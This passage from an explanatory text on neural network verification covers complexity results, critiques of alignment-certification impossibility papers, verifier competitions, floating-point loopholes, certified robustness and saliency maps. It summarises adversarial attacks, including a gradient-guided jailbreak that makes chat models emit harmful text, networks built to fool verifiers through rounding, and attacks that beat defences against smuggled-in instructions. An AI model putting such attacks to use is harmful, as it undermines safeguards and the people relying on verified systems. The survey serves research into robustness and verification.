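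Nobody knows a method that always avoids this growth. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, study whether any input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets others. For robustness, the output condition describes a wrong label. The problem is NP-complete, so it is decidable and a "yes" is quick to check, but an algorithm that is fast on every instance exists if and only if P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

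Guy Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues used an input as the evidence for a "yes", but an input is a list of real numbers, and they had not shown that a suitable one with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the combination of units that are on. Once this combination is fixed, all the conditions are linear, and a computer can solve them in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing which units are on, not from the infinite number of inputs. If we limit the number of ReLU units in advance, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

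The other half of the proof shows that the problem is as hard as any in NP. It starts from 3SAT, a standard puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as

> (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

The network receives a number r for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the first clause it computes

> 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃),

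which is 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. Where a clause contains "not X", the network uses 1 − r in place of r. The network adds up the results, so its output for this puzzle is 3 exactly when every clause is true. If only X₁ is true, the output is 3. If all four variables are false, the first clause fails and the output is 2.

Inputs can be any real numbers, though, and an input of 1/2 would pass for true and false at once. With r = 1/2, the contradictory clauses (X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X) both give 1. Katz and colleagues had added units to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these units let through every value from 0 to 1. Their replacement computes

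> ReLU(r − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − r) − 1/2,

which is zero only if r is 0 or 1. The whole puzzle takes eleven ReLU units, one for each clause and two for each variable. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. An expanded version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves hardness for networks that contain only ReLU units and extends the proof of membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions.

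These networks were constructed to encode puzzles, not trained. The theorem leaves open whether the networks people use are easier to verify, and practical verifiers do handle some of them. The theorem's effect is also one-sided, because a single altered image is enough to prove that a network is not robust, while a proof of robustness may have to deal with a huge number of combinations.

An ordinary program that has no loops and uses only weighted sums, comparisons and if-statements translates into the same kind of formula as a ReLU network, and verifying it is equally hard in the worst case. ReLU networks are easier to verify than arbitrary programs because they have this restricted form, and a hand-written program of the same form is easier to verify for the same reason.

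### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z), which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, or the similar function tanh, whose range is −1 to 1. These are smooth curves that don't split into linear cases. The formula y(1 + e^z) = e^z describes a sigmoid unit, but it requires multiplication and the exponential function.

Tarski's decidability result covers multiplication, but whether it still holds with the exponential function added has been open since the 1950s. An algorithm that could decide every statement that includes the exponential function could also verify sigmoid networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function, NLReLU(z) = ln(max(0, z) + 1). An algorithm that could verify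 all of these networks would solve Tarski's problem.

The proof builds the exponential function out of sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. For every r between 0 and 1,

> ln r = σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r),

where σ⁻¹(r) is the number whose sigmoid is r, and likewise for tanh. With r = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is indeed ln 0.5. A formula can use an inverse simply by treating a unit's output as given and its input as unknown. The same exchange turns the logarithm into the exponential function, and the two together give multiplication, since xy = e^(ln x + ln y) for positive numbers.

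This construction uses all three functions, so it does not cover networks with only sigmoid units. Verifying those networks is no harder than Tarski's problem and could be easier. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verisig* that verifying them is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

They also prove, without assuming the conjecture, that the problem is decidable for one hidden layer under conditions they call mild. One condition is that e^b must be rational for every bias b. But computers store biases as rational numbers, and e^b is irrational for every rational b except zero, so the theorem as stated covers hardly any stored network. One could, however, replace each bias with a very close number that meets the condition.

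An approximate answer avoids Tarski's problem. Ivanov and colleagues show that verification of sigmoid networks is delta-decidable, which means that it becomes decidable if we relax every condition by a small amount δ. Suppose an output must stay below 0.5 and δ is 0.001. If the algorithm reports that no permitted input brings the output to 0.499, it has proved the network safe. If it reports that the output may reach 0.499, the network might break the limit or only come close to it, so a safe network can fail the check.

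For many applications a false alarm of this size doesn't matter, since few people would trust a controller that stays within its limit by less than a thousandth. Isac and colleagues note that verification with an error tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, so its worst-case difficulty is the same for both.

Tarski's problem also concerns only the exact functions. A processor works with a finite set of numbers, so the question is decidable for a network as it runs on a chip, however Tarski's problem is resolved. But because the chip rounds its results, a proof about real numbers does not automatically cover the calculation it performs.

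### Transformers and texts of any length

So far the number of inputs has been fixed, but a transformer encoder reads a text of any length. It gives one answer about the text, such as whether it is spam. Each run ends, because the encoder does not generate further text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. This question covers many practical ones. For example, to make sure that an encoder never accepts a data file in which a key lacks its value, we can ask whether it accepts any such file.

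The question is undecidable for idealised encoders with hard attention. The proof uses a puzzle with square tiles and rules about which tiles may go next to or below which others. The tiles form a triangle with n tiles in row n, and the text lists them row by row. The tile below any tile in row n is therefore n places later in the text.

One attention head can find each tile's neighbour on the right, and another can find the one below. The encoder accepts a text exactly when all neighbouring tiles fit together and the first and last tiles are the required ones. Successive rows can represent successive steps of a Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a triangle of tiles that meets these conditions exists.

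Bollig's proof for recurrent networks needed numbers with more and more digits. For the encoders, the question stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and the difficulty comes from the text's unlimited length.

Two restrictions make the question decidable. One is a maximum length. The problem is then NP-complete if we measure running time against the maximum itself. If we measure it against the number of digits needed to write the maximum (only seven for a million tokens), as is usual for numbers, the problem is complete for the much harder class NEXPTIME.

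The other restriction is to give every number in the encoder a fixed number of bits. The encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations. If it accepts a very long text, we can cut out some stretch of that text without changing the answer, and repeat this until the text is no longer than a known bound. We can therefore answer the question by checking every text up to that length. However, the bound is exponential in the size of the encoder, and Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder may represent positions in any way. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, even if P = NP.

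Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the undecidability result also holds for softmax attention. Whatever the answer, the obstacle for real models is the amount of computation required, because they use numbers with a fixed number of bits and process texts of limited length.

### The missing specification

The best-known piece of verified software is probably seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code meet a separate specification of what each call to the kernel must do. The developers could write that specification because they had decided what the kernel was for.

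We could calculate the maximum network's error only because the network also had a specification, max(x₁, x₂), which gives the right output for every input. An image classifier has no such specification. To verify that it recognises dogs, we would need a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that if anybody could write this formula, we probably wouldn't need the network.

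Robustness is a popular property to prove partly because it doesn't require a definition of the correct label for every image. The network or a person labels a given image, and robustness requires only that the label stay the same for nearby images. A classifier that labels every image a cat is therefore perfectly robust. A proof that a small network matches a large one has a similar limit, because the small network also makes the large one's mistakes.

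Controllers suit this kind of proof better, because people can often state a controller's task in terms of position and speed. Ivanov and colleagues verified that one sigmoid network drives a simulated car with a weak engine to the top of a hill, and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. These proofs combine the network with equations for the vehicle, so they apply to a real vehicle only as far as it follows those equations.

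### Claims that alignment cannot be verified

Agarwal (2026) argues from this literature, in *No Certificate for Alignment*, that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Alignment here means correct behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. According to the paper, any two of these properties are possible together.

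The first argument relies on NP-hardness for feedforward networks and on Rice's theorem for architectures that can simulate every program. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models can't do this, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, so the argument about them rests on NP-hardness alone. Agarwal claims NP-hardness for every non-trivial property. That claim is too strong, because whether a network's output for the input 0 is positive is a non-trivial property that one forward pass can settle.

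The enormous number of linear regions in a large network, which Agarwal also points to, doesn't by itself make a property hard to check. If none of a ReLU network's weights are negative, raising an input can never lower the output. Running the network once with every input at its maximum therefore gives the highest output over a range of inputs, however many regions there are.

The second argument is that a fast verifier can test only a finite number of inputs, while a misaligned system may differ from an aligned one only on inputs the verifier never tried. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 when its input x is greater than a parameter θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests on any other inputs give the same results for both.

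But the paper defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and anyone who can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The argument therefore applies to testing from outside but not to verifiers that use the weights. For example, five corner calculations were enough to prove the bound of 0.853 for infinitely many inputs.

If the second argument applied to verifiers that read the weights, it would prove that P and NP are different. Agarwal maintains that this barrier would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, Sälzer and Lange's result would provide a fast, sound and complete verifier for linear properties of ReLU networks.

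In an experiment accompanying the theorems, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. A sound but rough method, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values, certified this property for regions covering up to 49% of that square of inputs, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more.

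The failure shows how rough the method is, and no theorem rules out a better answer. Thirty-two straight lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so a computer could check this network exactly by solving a few hundred small sets of linear conditions. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false on the full square. If it is, a sound verifier must withhold the certificate.

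Only the older result in the three-way conflict still stands. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all ReLU networks and all linear properties. Developers therefore have good reason to follow Agarwal's advice and state which inputs a safety claim covers and what it does not cover.

Gumbau Mezquita uses logic to reach a similar three-way conflict, distinguishing general AI, which can express arithmetic on whole numbers, from narrow AI, which stays within a decidable theory such as Tarski's. By this definition, every feedforward ReLU network is narrow, whatever it can do. The paper also claims that tractable certification is possible for narrow systems, but decidability does not imply this, and the NP-hardness of ReLU verification makes it unlikely.

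The paper's main new claim is that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every rule of self-modification, whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor would not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor.

Both claims assume that the next version could be anything. A developer could instead permit only changes that come with a proof of safety, a method known as proof-carrying code. A fairly simple program can check a finished proof, so checking doesn't require a second general intelligence. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method but regards all such restrictions as sacrifices, for example of the freedom to make arbitrary changes.

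Both papers assume that someone has already defined alignment mathematically. In Agarwal's example the definition is θ ≤ 0.05. Nobody has such a formula for a language model that answers questions or writes software, so even a perfect verifier could check only partial properties such as robustness.

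## Measuring how a small change of input changes the output

Practical verifiers can't try every combination of units. They avoid most of that work by using information about how small changes of input affect a network's output. Some of this information comes from the gradient, the list of slopes that training also uses.

### All the slopes in one backward pass

The network that almost computes a maximum is small enough to show how backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, works. Written in one line, the network's output is

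> 0.24 ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

For the inputs (3, 2) all three units are on. Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the inputs. A small increase in one unit's activation raises the output by 0.24, 0.84 or 0.97 times as much, depending on the unit. A ReLU unit that is on passes a change through at full size, and a unit that is off blocks it. To get the slope for x₁, we multiply each of the three numbers by the weight that connects x₁ to that unit, and add:

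> 0.24 × 0.33 + 0.84 × (−0.1) + 0.97 × 1.03 = 0.9943.

The same sum for x₂ gives −0.0019. Near (3, 2), the output therefore changes almost one for one with x₁ and barely changes with x₂, as it should when x₁ is the larger input.

Each weight is used in one multiplication in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, so computing the output and all the input slopes takes about twice as much computation as computing the output alone. Training needs the slopes for the weights, which take about one more multiplication per weight. The input slopes could also be estimated by changing one input at a time, but this would take an extra forward pass for each input value, and a classifier can have 150,528 of them.

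A slope describes how the output changes only near the point where it is measured. At (9, 1) the slope for x₂ is again −0.0019, so lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 should raise the output by about 0.002. The output actually rises from 9.017 to 9.775, because the middle unit switches off as x₂ falls. The gradient is exact over any distance within one linear region, but it doesn't show where the region ends.

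### Slopes of ordinary programs

Some programs have no useful slopes. For example, the program "if x exceeds 0.5, return 1, otherwise return 0" has a slope of zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the slope is undefined. At x = 0.2, the slope therefore doesn't show whether to raise or lower x to get an output of 1.

An image classifier's final label also changes in jumps, so analysts use the scores behind the label, which change gradually. Gradient descent needs informative slopes to train a network, whereas someone writing an ordinary program usually has no reason to provide them.

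Slopes can also be computed for ordinary programs, using automatic differentiation, of which backpropagation is a special case. It records the arithmetic that a program performs on one input and then works back through the record to calculate the slopes. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that, for a program made only of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, computing the output and all its slopes takes at most about five times as many operations as computing the output alone. Weather centres use the slopes of large forecasting programs to find the starting conditions that best fit their observations.

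The record covers only the branch the program took, so the threshold program gets a slope of 0 without any warning of the jump. Automatic differentiation can even produce a wrong slope. Bollig's exact maximum network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), outputs x₂ whenever x₂ is the larger input, so its slope for x₂ should be 1 at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0. Common software such as PyTorch returns 0 because two of the units receive an input of exactly zero, where ReLU has a corner and the software uses a slope of 0.

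Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010), in *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, developed rules for proving that an ordinary program's output has no jumps. For an if-statement, the basic requirement is that both branches give the same result on the boundary between them. "If x₁ exceeds x₂, return x₁, otherwise return x₂" meets this requirement, but the threshold program does not. They applied the analysis to classic algorithms for sorting and for finding shortest paths. A programmer has to ensure continuity, whereas a ReLU network is continuous by construction. Continuity is a weak property, though, because a continuous function can still be extremely steep.

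### Searching for an input that fails

The gradient makes it easy to find an input that shows a classifier is not robust. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that altering an image too slightly for people to notice can change a classifier's answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one gradient is often enough to find a small change that makes a classifier mislabel an image. Their method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient for that pixel. In their best-known example, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an invisible change of 0.007 per pixel, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

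The number of inputs can explain why small changes to each one add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a digit classifier has 784 pixels, its score has a slope of size 0.01 with respect to each pixel, and we change every pixel by 0.1. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784. If we choose the directions at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only √784 × 0.001 = 0.028. Random noise is therefore a weak test of robustness, because an attacker who uses the gradient gets 28 times the effect from changes of the same size.

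Stronger attacks take many small steps. Projected gradient descent moves the image back inside the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. Madry, Makelov and colleagues used this attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) on a network that classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly. Changes of at most 8 grey levels out of 255 reduced accuracy to 3.5%. Training on such attacks raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3%.

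Text is harder to attack this way because a token can't change by a small amount. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the gradient to narrow tens of thousands of possible token replacements to a few hundred. They then run the model to see which of these works, because the gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of replacing a whole token. Adding the resulting strings of near-gibberish to a request made the chat model Vicuna-7B produce a prescribed harmful sentence in 88% of cases and Llama-2-7B-Chat in 57%.

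### Proving that no input fails

A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have been too weak. Verifiers therefore add a second step. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), first searches for a counterexample using projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the output, which may prove that none exists. If the bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown".

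Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output stays below 11 when x₁ lies between 9 and 10 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The simplest kind of bound comes from interval arithmetic, the range-passing method from Agarwal's experiment:

| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ | 2.97 | 3.5 | 2.97 to 3.5 |
| −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ | −1 | 0.23 | 0 to 0.23 |
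| 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂ | 8.24 | 10.3 | 8.24 to 10.3 |

Combining the three ranges with the output weights gives a lower bound of 0.24 × 2.97 + 0.97 × 8.24 + 0.07 = 8.776 and an upper bound of 0.24 × 3.5 + 0.84 × 0.23 + 0.97 × 10.3 + 0.07 = 11.094. The true range, found by evaluating the network at the corners of its linear regions, is 9.017 to 10.853.

The bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The value 3.5 requires x₂ = 1 and the value 10.3 requires x₂ = 0, but interval arithmetic adds them as if both could occur at once. This kind of error accumulates in a network with many layers.

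One remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts. If x₂ is at most 0.5, the second unit is always off and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 10.877. If x₂ is at least 0.5, the bound is 10.595. Both are below 11, so the property holds on the whole box. When a bound is still too loose, the verifier splits that part again. It can also split on a unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. In the worst case the verifier still has to check an exponential number of combinations, but it drops every branch it can prove safe.

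The other remedy is to track how the units depend on the inputs. The first and third units are always on in this box, so they are linear. Only the middle unit can switch, and its weighted sum z lies between −1 and 0.23. On this range, ReLU(z) is at most 0.187(z + 1), the straight line joining its values at the two ends, and at least αz for any α from 0 to 1. Bounding ReLU(z) by these two lines puts the whole output between two linear formulas, whose extremes are easy to find at the corners of the box.

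The upper formula gives 10.853, which is exact. The lower formula gives 8.824 + 0.193α, which is 8.824 when α = 0 and 9.017 when α = 1, and the latter is also exact. Any choice of α is valid, so a verifier can search for the best one by gradient ascent without risking a false proof. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, optimises its bounds this way. The β stands for a technique that accounts for split units in the bounds. Most of the arithmetic runs on graphics processors, as in training.

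### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP gives all tools the same networks and properties, and computers of equal cost. Eight teams competed in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 92%. SuperSimple solved 46% using only a gradient search and one round of bounds.

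| Problem set | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier, reworded sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, robustness | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, robustness | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
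| CIFAR-100 classifiers, robustness | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, robustness | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, robustness | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change by one grey level. The transformers also multiply activations together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. Their designers had already cut them down to two or three layers to make verification possible.

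The tools solved 36 traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples, and proved none of the classifiers robust. The classifiers' units output only 1 or −1, like the threshold program, which makes both slopes and bounds less useful.

The overall 94% depends heavily on which problems the organisers included. Almost a third of them involve the sentence classifier, a tiny network whose input is a language model's summary of each sentence as 30 numbers. The proofs do not cover the language model itself. Several image problems, by contrast, exclude cases that a simple method could prove, so the remaining cases are harder than average.

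Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a wrong proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any competitor, but gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. The designers of the transformer set warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

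Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of problems used six image classifiers trained this way. The best of them labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2 grey levels. For changes of 8 grey levels, accuracy fell to about 57% and the proven share to about 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds for each photograph, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000.

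### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs do not cover the processor's rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate its effects with short sums. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 has one binary digit too many for the single-precision format. The order of the operations also matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, and a processor that adds many numbers in parallel may not use the same order every time.

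Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences as a switch. A sum like the ones above gives different results depending on the precision or the order of operations, and the result determines how the rest of the network behaves. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including those that carefully handle their own rounding errors. A more precise verifier would not help, because it would describe the real-number network more accurately while the deployed network still rounds its results.

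Somebody has to build such a switch on purpose. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually shifts the outputs very slightly and matters mainly for inputs close to a boundary. VNN-COMP had a rule for such borderline cases in 2026. A counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if it broke the property, with no tolerance allowed, when the organisers ran the network in a fixed software environment. Counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to 0.0001 earned points but could not refute a proof.

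Another option is to verify the network's code, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight such tools on 912 tasks. ESBMC, run without extra models of the mathematical functions, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. The tasks differ from those in VNN-COMP, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but modelling every rounding step clearly puts a severe limit on how much general-purpose tools can verify.

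### Limits on steepness

Another guarantee takes less computation and uses a single number for the whole network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 1.5 points above "dog" for an image, and the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 30 with respect to the largest change in any pixel. "Cat" will then still score higher than "dog" if every pixel changes by less than 1.5/30 = 0.05. No search is necessary, and the same constant works for every image.

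A good constant is hard to find. For the small network, the best possible value is 2.029, which comes from the region where only the first and third units are on. The slopes there are 1.0783 and −0.9511, and the constant is the sum of their absolute values. Finding this value required checking every region.

The usual shortcut is to bound how much each layer can enlarge a change, then multiply the bounds. The first layer can enlarge a change by a factor of at most 1.03 + 1.03 = 2.06, and the second by at most 0.24 + 0.84 + 0.97 = 2.05, so 2.06 × 2.05 = 4.22 is a valid constant. This is twice as large as necessary. On the box used above, it places the output between 7.73 and 11.95, a looser bound than interval arithmetic gives. In a deep network, the excess factors from each layer multiply.

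Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks* that computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Designers can avoid this computation by building every layer with a constant of at most 1, which guarantees that the whole network's constant is also at most 1, whatever its depth. Networks trained under this restriction are usually somewhat less accurate.

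### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a different classifier that is robust by design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run the original classifier on each noisy copy, and return the most frequent label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the original classifier gives the winning label with probability p, and p is more than 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a distance of

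> R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to noisy copies of the image with probability p = 0.99, the most fragile has a flat boundary 2.33σ away from the image. Moving the image straight to that boundary puts half of the noisy copies on each side, so the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same p keeps its majority for every shift shorter than 2.33σ.

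We don't know the exact probability p that a noisy copy of an image receives the most common label, so we estimate it by sampling, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that p ≥ 0.99993, which limits the certified radius R to 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise permits a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

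On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled within a distance of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an image-generating network to remove the noise before classification. These networks are far too large for exact verifiers. But if an attacker spreads a distance of 0.5 evenly over all 150,528 values in an image, each value can change by only a third of a grey level.

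The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so it applies to any program that returns a label. For example, at x = 0.7 with σ = 0.1, the threshold program returns 1 with probability 0.977, and R = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the jump at 0.5. Smoothing also gives this program a slope, because the probability of a 1 rises gradually with x. For this kind of guarantee, a neural network has no advantage over other software that is fast enough to run 100,000 times.

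### When gradient search finds nothing

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to a classifier. The slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the whole system is too, and projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point. The classifier looks robust although it is about as easy to fool as before, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

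*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included a step with no useful gradient, some made random changes that gave a different gradient each time, and others ran so many computations in a row that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded.

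Attackers can get around each kind of masked gradient. To get past the rounding step, an attacker runs the system normally on the forward pass and ignores the rounding on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is wrong, but close enough to be useful. To get past random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Athalye and colleagues used methods like these to break six of the seven defences completely, leaving each with an accuracy below 10%, and the seventh partially. The training method of Madry and colleagues, one of the two defences without masked gradients, kept an accuracy of about 47%.

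Later studies found the same problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences, although many of their developers had tried to follow the advice from 2018. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four automatic attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and tested more than 50 published models with them. All but one were less robust than their developers had claimed, often by over ten percentage points. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past twelve defences that were meant to protect language models against harmful or smuggled-in instructions. Its attacks beat most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

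SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in VNN-COMP, includes some with counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary gradient search. SuperSimple, which uses such a search, found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A failed gradient search is weak evidence of robustness, especially if someone has tampered with the gradient.

### Saliency maps

A classifier might recognise cars by the highway in the background (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). It would do well on ordinary test photographs but fail on a car in a living room. To find which parts of an image a network relies on, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*) computed the slope of a label's score with respect to each pixel and displayed the sizes of the slopes as a picture, called a saliency map. Others have since proposed many variants,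 often because the plain version looks noisy.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several variants in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map that explains its answers should change too. The maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which uses the activations of a late layer, did change. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map after they had randomised the later layers.

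In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some methods still produced convincing outlines of the digits. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network at all, produces similar pictures. People tend to trust a map that outlines the object, even though the outline can come from the image alone.

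Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained much of this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations*. They showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, whichever label we compute it for.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticise the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They note that randomising the later layers leaves the activations of the earlier ones untouched. Large activations are still likely to have large effects, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape. They also show that meaningless noise can score well, because it changes completely each time. A poor result is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but the test can't certify or rank methods. Guided backpropagation still looks bad, because there is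 an independent explanation of what it draws.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A single gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, a limitation many later methods try to avoid. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and averages each feature's gradient along the straight path to the actual input. It then multiplies each average by how much that feature changed along the path. SHAP instead averages the effect of adding each feature to different subsets of the others. Both methods are complete, meaning the credits they assign to features add up to the difference between the output and a baseline value. They are also linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in those two models.

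These properties sound reasonable, but they leave out a great deal. Consider three small networks with one input:

> a(x) = ReLU(x)
> b(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1)
> c(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 3)

All three networks output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With 0 as the baseline, any such method must give x a credit of 1 in every case, because of completeness. But if we raise x slightly above 1, the first network's output rises, the second's stays the same, and the third's falls. The credit can't be used to predict which of these will happen, but here the plain gradient can, since it is 1, 0 and −2 respectively.

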